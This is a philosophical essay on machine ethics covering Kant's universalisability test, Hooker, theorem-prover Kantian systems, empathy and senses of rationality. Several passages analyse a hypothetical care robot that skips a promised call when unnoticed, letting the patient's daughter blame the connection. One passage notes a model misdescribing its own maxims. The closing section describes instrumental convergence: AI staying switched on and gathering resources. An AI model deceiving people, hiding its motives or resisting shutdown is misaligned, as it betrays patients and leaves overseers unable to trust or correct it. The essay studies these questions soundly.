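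The third fact in Olson's proof is much too strong because, taken literally, it means that one false promise anywhere would end all trust in promises. Karli's own lie would then stop Jan believing her, and the contradiction would follow without universalising anything. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add expressions such as "most" to the logic. With that change, the proof might do what Kant intended.

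Olson also derives a duty to help others. Suppose Karli never helps anyone so that she has more leisure. If nobody helped anyone, she wouldn't be alive to enjoy it, because everyone needs help at some time. Kantians call this a *contradiction in the will* and think it creates a looser duty, to help sometimes and to some extent. But a machine that could power and repair itself might need no help, so the proof might not apply to it. Unlike Gauthier's theory, Kant's is supposed to protect people who have nothing to offer, yet on this version of the test an agent's duty to help still depends on its own needs.

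### The promised call as a maxim

Suppose the care robot's maxim is "when nobody would notice, I will skip a promised call to finish more chores". If everyone acted on the same principle, people would secretly break promises whenever doing so saved time, and everyone would know this. On the logical reading, the maxim fails because nobody would accept a promise, so there would be none to break.

The practical reading gives a less obvious result. Karli's lie works only if Jan believes it, but skipping a call saves the robot ten minutes whether or not anyone trusts robots. The robot would therefore still achieve its purpose of finishing more chores.

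A Kantian can reply that this description leaves out part of the purpose. The robot is counting on nobody finding out, which works only because the daughter will blame the connection. If robots were known to skip calls, she would suspect the robot instead. So if the robot's purpose is to finish more chores *without anyone finding out*, the universalised maxim defeats it. The universalised maxim also defeats the robot's purpose if the patient stopped ringing the nurses' desk in return for the calls, because she wouldn't have made that bargain with a robot she expected to cheat. The robot may also rely on promises, such as a nurse's promise to charge it overnight, and then it can't will a world without them.

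Kant would have no doubt that the robot must phone. But a robot that didn't care about being found out, had gained nothing by promising, and relied on nobody's word could skip the call and still pass the practical test. So the practical reading may not capture everything that is wrong with breaking a promise.

### Korsgaard on means and ends

Some of Hume's followers accept that we ought to take the means to our ends, but deny that reason requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that they can't hold both positions. A requirement has to be something a person can fail to meet. A man might say he wants to save his teeth but be too frightened to go to the dentist. If his end is just whatever he wants most when he chooses, then his end was to avoid the dentist, and he achieved it. On this view, nobody could be instrumentally irrational except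 by getting the facts wrong.

The man has failed only if saving his teeth was still his end after fear had overcome his desire to save them. Korsgaard thinks that it was, because he had committed himself to it, and that such a commitment is a law one gives oneself. The commitment can't come from desire, since it is supposed to hold even when fear is stronger than desire.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they measure how hard a language model tries. If a model's goal is whatever it actually pursues, a model asked to measure blocks hasn't failed at its goal when it stops too early. Researchers avoid this problem by taking the goal from the prompt, but then they are the ones setting the standard.

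A Humean could answer that the man has a lasting desire to keep his teeth and a passing fear of the drill, and that he is irrational when he acts on the fear. This is a reasonable account, but it must explain why people *should* act on lasting desires over passing ones, and that seems to require a norm that isn't itself a desire. Korsgaard's argument is strong up to this point. It doesn't yet lead to morality, because a poisoner who loses his nerve also fails to take the means to an end he has committed himself to. Korsgaard has further arguments for the moral law, but this one shows only that even instrumental rationality involves a norm.

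### Hooker's argument that autonomous machines are ethical

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, tries to get all the way from agency to morality. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Behaviour is an *action* only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by physical causes.
2. Reasons are universal. If they justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.
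3. So in choosing an action for certain reasons, I choose it for everyone who has those reasons.
4. If my reasons would no longer justify the action once everyone with those reasons took it, then I am both adopting a policy and rejecting it, which is incoherent.
5. Incoherent reasons can't explain what I did, so it wasn't an action.

It follows that all actions are ethical. A truly autonomous machine, which acts for reasons, would therefore be ethical too.

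The first step is plausible and applies easily to machines. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, and a hiccup isn't an action even though the person who hiccups is an agent. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. Hooker thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if such explanations regularly make sense of what it does, even if the owner could also predict all its behavior from its program.

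Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't agents because learned probabilities fully describe how they work and reasons don't guide their outputs. The first claim wouldn't trouble Hooker, who allows an action to have a complete mechanical explanation. The second would, if true, because a model's explanations, however persuasive, would not give its reasons. Keshet also argues that a model doesn't own its outputs as commitments. This is a serious problem for a machine that makes promises, since a promise is supposed to bind the speaker later.

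The step from the second premise to the third is much weaker. A chess player can admit that her opponent has as good a reason to win as she has without choosing that he should win. Hooker's argument requires us to will that others act on a reason, which is different from accepting that the reason applies to them.

The fourth step forbids some harmless actions. Someone may go shopping at seven in the morning because the shop is empty then. If everyone with that reason did the same, the shop would be full, but there is nothing wrong with shopping early. The step also allows some harmful actions. An agent that wanted as many people as possible to suffer would get more of what it wanted if everyone joined in. Hooker's separate principle against interfering with other agents' ethical plans would rule this out, but he defends it by arguing that if I override your plans for some reason, I endorse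 your overriding mine for the same reason. The example of the chess player shows what is wrong with that argument.

As for the last step, Hooker says that reasons needn't be good, only coherent enough to explain the behaviour, and "she lied because it was convenient" does explain a lie. The incoherence he finds in the liar's reasons appears only when we imagine everyone lying, but she is lying in a world where most people tell the truth.

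If wrongdoing is never an action, as Hooker concludes, then a murder is more like a hiccup than a choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for it. Hooker accepts that we should give up responsibility and use incentives and repairs instead. A machine could then be ethical in his sense without being a moral agent, since a moral agent can be responsible for what it does. Kant doesn't have to give up responsibility. As Dieter Schönecker explains in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, Kant holds that even a scoundrel has an autonomous will, though the scoundrel doesn't act on it.

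Arguments of this kind tend to have hidden gaps. The philosopher Alan Gewirth also tried to derive morality from agency. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that when researchers encoded his argument for a computer, theorem provers helped reveal some hidden issues in it. Hooker's third step would be worth checking in the same way.

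### Putting the test into a theorem prover

Kant's test seems like something computers could run, because they are good at finding contradictions. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways of doing this. A machine could check whether a maxim is consistent with the facts, add commonsense reasoning, or deliberate by looking for a coherent set, roughly as people do when they revise their beliefs. *Deontological Machine Ethics* points out that the first check may forbid only obvious contradictions. Commonsense reasoning is harder to program because it is *non-monotonic*, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, cutting someone open with a knife seems wrong until you learn that a surgeon is operating on a willing patient.

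Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a working system in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, by adding about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. In this system, to will a maxim is to perform its act whenever its circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if the agent reaches the goal by willing it and wouldn't otherwise. The system prohibits a maxim that stops being effective when everyone wills it.

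| Case | Verdict | What Singh told the system |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Prohibited | A lie aims at being believed, and nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells |
| Joking | Permissible | A joke can succeed even if nobody believes it |
| Lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is | Permissible | The murderer hides his intentions and believes what you tell him |

The assumption about lying is more careful than Olson's, since trust disappears only when *everyone* tells the falsehood. Korsgaard argues that the lie to the murderer would still work if everyone told it, because the murderer thinks you don't know who he is. Singh encoded Korsgaard's assumptions, but according to a comment in the code, they were too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them. The system's verdict about the murderer is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it matches Korsgaard's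 without relying on her argument.

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a system is faithful to Kant. One requires that obligations never contradict each other. The new system passed all eight, an earlier attempt by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without Kant's formula passed none. Singh used the tests while developing the system, which weakens this evidence. More interestingly, the formula becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh had found no discussion of this in the literature on Kant.

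### Why choosing the maxim needs judgement

Neither Singh's system nor Olson's can work out the maxim from a situation. Someone has to supply it, and the choice can decide the verdict. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes the test, because a few lying John Does wouldn't destroy anyone's trust. The name seems irrelevant, but the test doesn't determine which circumstances are relevant. We can't just ban narrow circumstances, because "when the patient is allergic to penicillin" is narrow but relevant.

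A bad description can also make an innocent act look wrong. Some critics worry that Kant's test forbids a man from marrying another man, because humanity would die out if all men did so. Singh reports the usual reply, that the man's maxim is to marry the person he loves, and everyone could follow that maxim. One has to know what marriage is for to see this. Olson gives the opposite example, in which a murderer makes her act look innocent by describing it as destroying a collection of cells.

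Kant thought that applying a rule takes judgement, which no further rule can replace. If we needed a rule for deciding when a rule applies, we would need another for deciding when to apply that one, and so on without end. He concluded that judgement is a talent which people can practise but nobody can teach. Schönecker considers the argument that computers can't have this talent because they follow rules, but declines to defend it, since human intuition may also follow rules we are unaware of. The argument is even less persuasive for language models, because they learn to recognise a broken promise from examples, which is closer to practice than to being given a rule.

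In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a functional equivalent of practical judgement. In Sanwoolu's view, they can form maxims that take account of the morally important facts, so developers could align AI with Kantian ethics without making it a moral agent. A language model could perhaps write the maxims and a theorem prover could test them.

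The weak point would be the model's honesty about its own maxims. A robot that was behind on its chores might describe skipping the call as "giving priority to urgent work", and the prover could not detect the misdescription. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found broad agreement in the models' ethical judgements, but warns that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways. People do this too. Having somebody else write the maxim would help.

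### Acting from duty

Even a machine that always found the right maxim might not be moral in Kant's sense, because he distinguishes acting *in accordance with* duty from acting *from* duty. A shopkeeper who gives the right change to keep his customers acts only in accordance with duty. Schönecker argues that a computer can do this at most, because it has no feelings.

Schönecker reads Kant as saying that we work out what is right by reason, not by feeling. But people, unlike God, have desires that conflict with the moral law, and on this reading we recognise the law's authority over us through a feeling of respect. Schönecker compares a computer to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any, and learns something new when she first sees red. A computer without feelings would similarly miss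 what it is like to be under an obligation, so it couldn't understand the categorical imperative.

Other Kant scholars reject this reading. They think that reason recognises the law's authority and that respect is the effect of this recognition on beings like us. If they are right, a machine without feelings might recognise the law's authority without feeling respect. Schönecker also admits two problems. The first is that God is supposed to will the good without needing to feel respect, so feeling can't be essential to every good will. He replies that God at least has a will and a computer has none, but this is a different argument from the one about feeling. The second is that if minds evolved from matter, a computer might one day have feelings too. He thinks this very unlikely, and sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This comparison overlooks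 the fact that a computer can discuss Kant, though that doesn't prove it feels anything.

In a 2018 article in the *Revista de Estudios Kantianos*, Schönecker also mentions a shorter argument that computers can't be moral, because morality presupposes freedom from natural causes and computers obey the laws of physics. The argument also covers quantum computers, because chance isn't freedom. But brains obey the laws of physics too. Kant answers that our actions have natural causes as they appear to us, but are free when we consider ourselves as we are apart from appearances. If a brain can be free in this way, physics alone can't rule out the same freedom for a computer.

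Some Kantians avoid these questions by asking less of machines. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) recommends that engineers focus on what Kant calls duties of right, which require that one's actions be compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. These duties concern outward conduct, so a robot could fulfil them without acting from duty. If the patient has a right to the call, for example, the robot fulfils its duty by phoning, whatever its motive.

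### Whether building a Kantian machine would be wrong

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that engineers would violate Kant's ethics by building a machine with everything Kant requires of a moral agent. His main objection, quoted in White's *Autonomous Reboot*, is that in creating such machines "we are treating them merely as means, and not also as ends in themselves". A Kantian machine would have dignity and deserve rights like ours, and Tonkens assumes that machine ethicists don't want to grant such rights. They also want machines that reliably do the right thing, whereas a free agent can do wrong. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* similarly argues that the moral law is an *ought* only for a being that can break it, so a genuine moral agent has to be capable of immorality, and that we can't morally want robots like that.

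The word "merely" matters in Tonkens's first objection. Parents who have a child partly because they want help on the farm don't wrong the child if they also care about its ends. Building a robot for a purpose needn't be wrong either, if its makers then respect it. But a manufacturer that sold such a robot, erased its memory when a customer complained and scrapped it when a new model came out would be treating it merely as a means. Hooker accepts that we couldn't throw away an autonomous household robot just because it was obsolete, and worries about where to put all the old ones.

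White agrees with Tonkens that a Kantian machine would have to be able to act immorally, but argues that the categorical imperative requires us to create such machines and give them rights. This is hard to believe, since it isn't clear whom we would wrong by not creating them. But Tonkens's objection is a good reason for a hospital not to order a Kantian care robot. The hospital would have to let the robot refuse its chores and accept that it might decide to break its promise to a patient.

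## Empathic rationality: judgement that takes in other people's standpoints

To apply Kant's test, someone must first describe the action, and a good description depends on seeing what matters to the people involved. Stenseke's list includes this ability under "empathic rationality", which is capable of moral imagination and reflective equilibrium. He cites Purves, Jenkins and Strawser for it, but the phrase seems to be his own. Their paper on autonomous weapons is about moral *judgement*, and they mention consciousness, practical wisdom and reflective equilibrium as possible requirements for it. They also quote the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that even someone with a decision procedure for ethics would need "moral sensitivity, perception, imagination, and judgment" to use it.

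Empathy plays little part in that argument. Two of the three, Jenkins and Purves, raised it a year later in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), where they called it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. So Stenseke's label combines the claim that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules with the claim that it requires empathy, and the two claims need separate arguments.

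### A nurse's mornings

Suppose a woman with dementia asks her nurse every morning where her husband is. He died six years ago.

*Moral perception* is noticing what matters in a situation. The nurse sees that the woman keeps looking at the door and turning her ring, and realises she is frightened. Someone who attended only to her request for information would miss her fear.

*Moral imagination* is working out how a situation looks to the other people in it, and what else one could do. If the nurse tells the truth, the woman will hear of her husband's death as if for the first time, and will hear of it again tomorrow. The nurse also thinks of asking her what he is like, which would avoid both telling her the truth and lying to her.

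The nurse can use *reflective equilibrium* when principles and judgements conflict. The nurse has always accepted the principle "never keep the truth from a patient", but judges that it would be cruel to announce the death every morning. The nurse then tries the principle "you may keep a painful truth from a patient", but this would also allow doctors to hide a man's cancer from him at his family's request. That seems wrong, since he may want to write a will and say goodbye. A better principle is that you may keep a painful truth from someone who can neither remember it nor use it. The nurse can also revise judgements to fit the principle. The nurse used to see no harm in falsely telling another patient that the garden was locked, to save a walk, but now rejects that judgement because he could have used the truth.

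The philosopher James Griffin, whom Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also quote, wrote in 1993 that going back and forth like this was the dominant view of method in ethics. The method doesn't guarantee a good result. A racist's principles may fit his judgements perfectly, and two thoughtful nurses may settle on different views. Using the method can reveal conflicts among someone's moral views, but the result depends partly on the views they started with.

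### The argument that morality has no rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection to autonomous weapons, besides the one about acting for the right reasons, is known as the anti-codifiability argument:

1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Machines can only follow rules.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

They meant this to hold for every future machine and not only for the technology of 2015.

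Several philosophers have defended the claim about moral judgement. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle and thoughtful the code, would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement needs general principles. Even philosophers who favour principles accept a weaker claim. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules without exceptions. The nurse's final principle probably has exceptions too, such as when a patient has previously asked her carers never to humour her.

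Purves, Jenkins and Strawser drew on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, for the claim about machines. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs explicit instructions, and that these could never capture the unspoken know-how people rely on. Much of the AI he first criticised did rely on explicit instructions, but many systems now learn from examples.

Delphi was an early attempt to do this for ethics. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They gave it no rule about friendship, but it judged that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is not. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, quotes the opinion of Delphi's makers that applying guidelines from ethical theory to complex real situations is "arbitrary and simplistic". They thus more or less agreed with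 McDowell about rules, and took this as a reason to build a machine that learns from cases.

McDowell's argument concerns *moral* rules, such as "never deceive a patient", and Delphi's program contains none. A computer does run Delphi by following rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but this no more rules out moral judgement than the chemical laws governing nurses' neurons rule it out in nurses. Semler makes a similar point, that codifiability is a problem about one way of programming machines, and that an artificial agent need not work from a moral rulebook.

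The best reply for Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is that learning from examples isn't enough either. Groff and Symons (2023) hold that practical wisdom depends neither on rules nor on generalising from past cases. A finite set of examples fits many generalisations. A child who learns not to hit, bite or kick will usually see that tripping someone up is wrong too, because the child already knows what it is like to fall over and to want revenge. A machine has no such background and may generalise in ways that would never occur to us. It could learn that lies are wrong when the description of them sounds disapproving.

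A system that learns from past judgements may inherit their blind spots. People once saw nothing wrong with much of what we now call sexual harassment, until some of them noticed what others were overlooking. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, raises this sort of worry about courts that leave decisions to AI.

These difficulties are serious, but they don't show that no machine could exercise moral judgement. People also learn from a finite number of examples and inherit blind spots. Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about falling over and wanting revenge, which may supply some of the background they lack. Researchers have to test how well these models generalise. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, proposes a suitable standard by asking whether machines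 could have the moral sensitivity that seems to underlie reliably doing the right thing, whether or not they are full moral agents. In 2025, the models that did worse than people when the scenarios had no morally loaded wording fell short of this standard, which is a reason to distrust those models but doesn't establish a limit on machines in general.

Some designs also combine principles with cases, as reflective equilibrium does. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg distinguish top-down methods, which start from principles, from bottom-up ones, which start from examples, and propose a hybrid for deciding who should get a donated kidney. A machine built this way would benefit from the adjustments people had made, but it would need to make some of its own before we could call it rational in Stenseke's sense.

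### Two kinds of empathy

Steinberg, in *An Epistemic Case for Empathy*, argues that empathy helps us know things because it gives us information in a form that is easy to use. If you wince when you picture a friend reading the letter you are about to send, you have learned something about the letter. This is a reason to treat empathy as part of rationality, although we often contrast it with reason. It leaves open whether a being without empathy could learn the same things in some other way.

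Whether morality requires empathy depends on the kind of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person feels, and *affective empathy* is feeling it with them. A con man who notices a widow's loneliness and uses it to get her savings has cognitive empathy but perhaps no affective empathy. Philosophers have tried to find out which kind morality requires by comparing two groups of people.

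### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths often know moral rules well but break them without remorse, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, observes that autistic people are also said to lack empathy, yet don't seem to share the psychopath's indifference to morality. If so, a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. Kennett thinks the moral thinking of "high-functioning" autistic people supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's, since they seem to reach morality through reason rather than shared feeling.

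In 2014, Elisa Aaltola concluded instead that moral agency requires affective empathy, as Semler reports. On Aaltola's account, autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, and the reverse is true of psychopaths. Autistic people would then be moral agents because they feel with others, and psychopaths would not. On this view, machines without feelings could never be moral agents.

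Both arguments rest on rough generalisations about people who differ greatly from one another. Autistic people's supposed difficulty in reading others may also be mutual. A chapter by Milton, Waldock and Keates in Mezzenzana and Peluso's *Conversations on Empathy* discusses the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. A test in which autistic people interpret the faces of non-autistic people would not show how well non-autistic people read autistic people.

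Semler accepts Aaltola's description of psychopaths but rejects the inference that moral agency requires affective empathy. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand what is wrong but don't care enough to avoid it. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be something other than a lack of affective empathy, since many of them are also poor at governing their own conduct. Showing that affective empathy is necessary would require people who lack it but are otherwise normal. Semler thinks an agent with cognitive empathy alone could take account of every morally relevant fact about people's feelings.

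Aaltola, like Véliz, therefore needs to explain what feeling adds. Feeling might supply the motive to act. That may be true of people, but the tired woman who visited her former neighbour out of duty seems to be an exception.

### Robots without feelings

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares today's robots to psychopaths because they have no feelings. Engineers could at most program them to follow rules, and he thinks such robots would be dangerous. He suggests that engineers might one day build robots that learn to create the *appearance* of emotion. This does not trouble him much, because people also rely on appearances when they deal morally with one another.

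We rely on outward signs of emotion, usually with good reason. Someone's tears are decent evidence of grief because crying convincingly on purpose is hard, and most people have no motive to do it. If a manufacturer trains its robot to look sorry whenever it has hurt someone, the look is a result of the training and is no evidence that the robot will be more careful next time. A robot that looked indifferent but was more careful would be preferable.

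The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading in one respect. A psychopath is dangerous partly because he has ordinary human appetites for money, sex and status, and no sympathy to restrain them. A robot without sympathy need not have those appetites. Semler suggests that an agent without consciousness might have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. Whether it had such desires would depend on how people built it, so a robot with the wrong goal could still be as dangerous as Coeckelbergh fears.

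*The heart of an AI* defends the view of Hume and Adam Smith that moral judgement depends on sympathy. It compares an AI system to a researcher who has watched pigeons for years. The researcher may predict their routes very well but can't navigate by the earth's magnetic field, as the pigeons do, because people lack the sense for it. In the same way, an AI system might learn which actions people approve of without having a moral sense. But the researcher could use a compass, and if our emotions detect something morally important, such as another person's distress, an instrument without emotions may be able to detect it too. The analogy works better if emotions are part of what makes an action wrong, as some of Hume's followers believe, rather than a way of detecting that it is wrong. Even then, a machine could keep track of what people feel and act accordingly.

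Semler also doubts that having felt pleasure and pain, as Véliz requires, helps us much in understanding others. Someone who has been sad in ordinary ways can't claim from that to understand severe depression. And we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. The octopus is the better example, but Véliz could say that we care about its suffering only because we know what our own is like. The dispute extends to responsibility, where Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds against Neil Levy's claim that felt consciousness is irrelevant.

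### Testing language models for empathy

Language models do well on tests of cognitive empathy. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six of them, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The tests describe situations and ask what someone is likely to feel or should do. In one item, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is praised for it, and the best answer is that Michael should talk to his superior. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in earlier studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult for human participants as the originals.

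These tests measure knowledge of how emotions usually work, and their questions include the relevant facts. The frightened woman with dementia gives her nurse much less information. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can reason about feelings someone has described, and weaker evidence that it would notice feelings without being told about them.

Other researchers have asked how empathic the models *seem*. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 participants read replies to people describing good or bad experiences. The participants rated an AI system's replies as more compassionate than those of human writers, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

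In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to write all the replies but told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive. The two results are compatible, because a reply can be better written and still comfort you less if you believe that nobody felt anything while writing it. People seem to want affective empathy from whoever is consoling them, not just a correct account of their feelings.

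Neither of these experiments measures affective empathy in the models, and it is hard to see how ratings of a text could. They measure the appearance that Coeckelbergh had in mind, which models already produce very well. Newer models have replaced the ones in all three studies. *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (DeBaets, 2014) lists "empathy in action" among the things a machine would need to become a moral agent, and none of the three studies looked at actions. A test of that would give a model a task, let it discover partway through that finishing the task would humiliate somebody, and check whether it then acted differently.

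### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Economists have a more exact way to take up other people's standpoints. In the 1950s John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, proposed that a moral judgement is the preference you would have if you were equally likely to be anyone affected. You first imagine being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If you hate opera and she loves it, you have to imagine the evening at the opera as she would enjoy it. You then put everyone's utilities on a common scale and treat the choice as a gamble with the same chance of being each of the *n* people. If your preferences obey the axioms of decision theory, you will rank outcomes by

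W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is the average utility. Harsanyi thought he had derived a form of utilitarianism from consistent preference and impartiality.

Suppose a care robot can divide its evening between two patients in either of two ways. One gives the first patient a utility of 9 and the second a utility of 1, and the other gives each of them 4. Which is better depends on how one weighs them:

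| Way of weighing the two patients | 9 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being either | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of the worse-off patient | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the square roots | 2 | 2 |
| Equal chance, with the second patient's utilities doubled | 5.5 | 6 |

Harsanyi's observer prefers the unequal evening, by 5 to 4. Someone who follows John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off prefers the equal one. Taking square roots is a compromise that counts a gain for more the worse off a person is, and it produces a tie here. The numbers are utilities, which already reflect how much risk the observer would accept, so caution is no reason to prefer a safe 4 to a gamble between 9 and 1. To prefer the equal evening, one has to care about how utility is distributed, or reject Harsanyi's use of the axioms.

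The last row of the table concerns the common scale. Perhaps the robot has underestimated how much its company means to the second patient, who says little. If each of her units should count double, Harsanyi's own method favours the equal evening. More generally, if each of her units is worth k of the first patient's, the equal evening has the higher total when 4 + 4k is greater than 9 + k, which is when k is greater than 5/3. An observer therefore needs an exchange rate between people's units, and some basis for setting it.

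Binmore, the defender of revealed preference, calls the preferences that contain this exchange rate *empathetic*. They compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another, as when you would rather be Eve eating an apple than Adam wearing a fig leaf. He distinguishes them from *sympathetic* preferences, which, unlike empathetic ones, require you to care about Eve's welfare. He thinks societies developed empathetic preferences because they help people agree on fair bargains, and that the exchange rate is a product of a society's history. He also argues that Harsanyi's result needs some outside power to enforce it, and that people who have to police their own agreements would settle on something closer to Rawls's equal division.

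Imagining other people's positions, however accurately, doesn't settle how much weight to give their interests. A con man can imagine a widow's position accurately and still give her interests no weight. Harsanyi's observer is impartial only because Harsanyi stipulated an equal chance of being each person, and that equality is a moral assumption that doesn't come from empathy.

### The promised call from three standpoints

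If the robot skipped the call, nobody would feel much worse this evening. The patient would go to sleep assuming her daughter had heard the news, and the daughter would be mildly annoyed with the telephone company. So a robot that had only affective empathy, meaning it shared what the two women felt, might have little reason to phone.

Moral imagination gives the robot a better one. It can ask what the patient would think if she knew. She would probably mind the missed call, and mind even more that the robot had counted on her not asking. Her standpoint includes what she wants to be true as well as what she will experience. The daughter, too, wants to hear about her mother, not just to be given a harmless explanation for the silence.

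The robot could then check the principle it would be acting on. The principle "You may break a promise to save work if nobody will notice" would also permit a night nurse to skip the hourly check on a sleeping patient. If the robot is not willing to accept that, it should give up the principle and make the call.

The robot also has other patients to consider. Suppose its unfinished chore is to refill the water jugs of twelve of them, who could manage until morning but would each gain 1 unit of utility from being slightly more comfortable. If the call is worth 6 to the lonely patient and 3 to her daughter, a robot that reasons like Harsanyi's observer compares 12 with 9 and skips the call. A robot that gives priority to the worst-off would make the call if the lonely patient was worse off than the others. The two robots could choose differently even if they had imagined all fourteen people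 equally well.

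## Arguments that shift between senses of "rational"

Many arguments about machine morality show that machines are rational in one sense and then draw a conclusion that follows only from another. A machine built to maximise a charity's income, for example, would be rational in the AI engineer's sense, because it would do whatever brought in the most money. It wouldn't be rational in the sense of being self-interested, because it would keep none of the money. To check such arguments, one has to know which senses imply which others.

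| If a being … | must it also … | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| maximises its own interest | pursue a goal? | Yes. Its goal is its own advantage. |
| maximises its own interest | respond to moral reasons? | No. Hobbes's Foole breaks any covenant that has stopped paying. |
| has consistent preferences | pursue a goal? | No. A machine that is indifferent between all outcomes obeys all four axioms and pursues nothing. |
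| pursues a goal effectively | maximise its own interest? | No. The charity's machine gains nothing. |
| pursues a goal effectively | have consistent preferences? | No. A collector who prefers vase A to B, B to C and C to A may arrange each swap very skilfully. |
| pursues a goal effectively | be able to deliberate on reasons? | No. A dog can track down a sausage. |
| serves its desires, as Hume describes | maximise its own interest? | No. Hume's mother ruins her health nursing her child. |
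| serves its desires, as Hume describes | live by Kant's moral law? | No. The sensible knave cheats whenever it is safe and profitable. |
| responds to moral reasons | live by a law it gives itself? | No. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim although his own principles forbid it. |
| responds to moral reasons | take effective means to its ends? | No. A kind friend may come to help you move house and drop the piano. |
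| lives by Kant's moral law | respond to moral reasons? | Yes, on Kant's theory, because the law gives every rational being a reason. |
| lives by Kant's moral law | have moral imagination? | No. A nurse may dutifully tell a woman with dementia every morning that her husband is dead. |
| has moral imagination and reflective equilibrium | respond to moral reasons? | No. A con man may picture a widow's loneliness vividly and hold principles that fit his judgements perfectly, all of them in his own favour. |

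The same cases rule out most of the other implications between senses. Huck gains nothing by helping Jim, for example, so responding to moral reasons doesn't imply self-interest either. The point about dogs comes from Himma, who counts them as agents because they act, but not as rational agents, because he holds that only people can deliberate on reasons. Companies are a harder case. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats companies and AI systems as non-human agents with goals, and asks separately whether they could engage in normative reasoning.

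Even writers who define their terms can merge two senses of "rational". In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says rationality is what gets you the things you want. Guan also quotes the economist Avinash Dixit, who says people choose rationally if they know their own preferences and pick the option they like best. Guan treats both as instrumental rationality. But someone can pick the option she likes best and still not get what she wants, because she is badly wrong about what it will lead to.

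### "Machines are rational, so they will be selfish"

In the arguments below, the words in italics give the meaning that makes each premise plausible.

1. AI systems are rational. *(They choose actions that bring about a goal.)*
2. Rational agents seek their own advantage. *(They maximise their own interest.)*
3. So AI systems will seek their own advantage.

One of Stenseke's sentences could supply the second premise, though he doesn't make this argument himself. He warns engineers against oversimplifying, and writes that the "rational agent" of economics, game theory and AI reduces human behaviour to self-interested agents who maximise some given utility. He cites Russell and Norvig's textbook, but the agent in that textbook need not be self-interested, since the performance measure it maximises could be a charity's income. Later in the paper, Stenseke lists self-interest and goal-directed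 behaviour as separate senses of rationality.

People on both sides of the debate about whether machines can be moral have held that machines are not self-interested. Wilks, in *A moral companion*, recalls that the AI pioneer Donald Michie thought drivers would prefer traffic lights to a policeman because they could trust the lights to be fair. Michie considered this lack of self-interest a merit, but Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, thought it prevented machines from making ethical decisions at all, since a machine that makes them must be tempted to do the wrong thing. Wilks replies that no classic ethical theory requires an agent to have a personal stake in the outcome. Temptation doesn't seem to require one either. A charity's machine, for example, might be tempted to lie to donors even though all the money would go to famine relief.

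The argument is stronger if "rational" means goal-directed throughout. Just as the care robot might guard its charger to help patients, AI systems will tend to stay switched on and gather money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this tendency *instrumental convergence*. This version concludes only that AI systems will tend to act in ways that look selfish, but that is still worrying.

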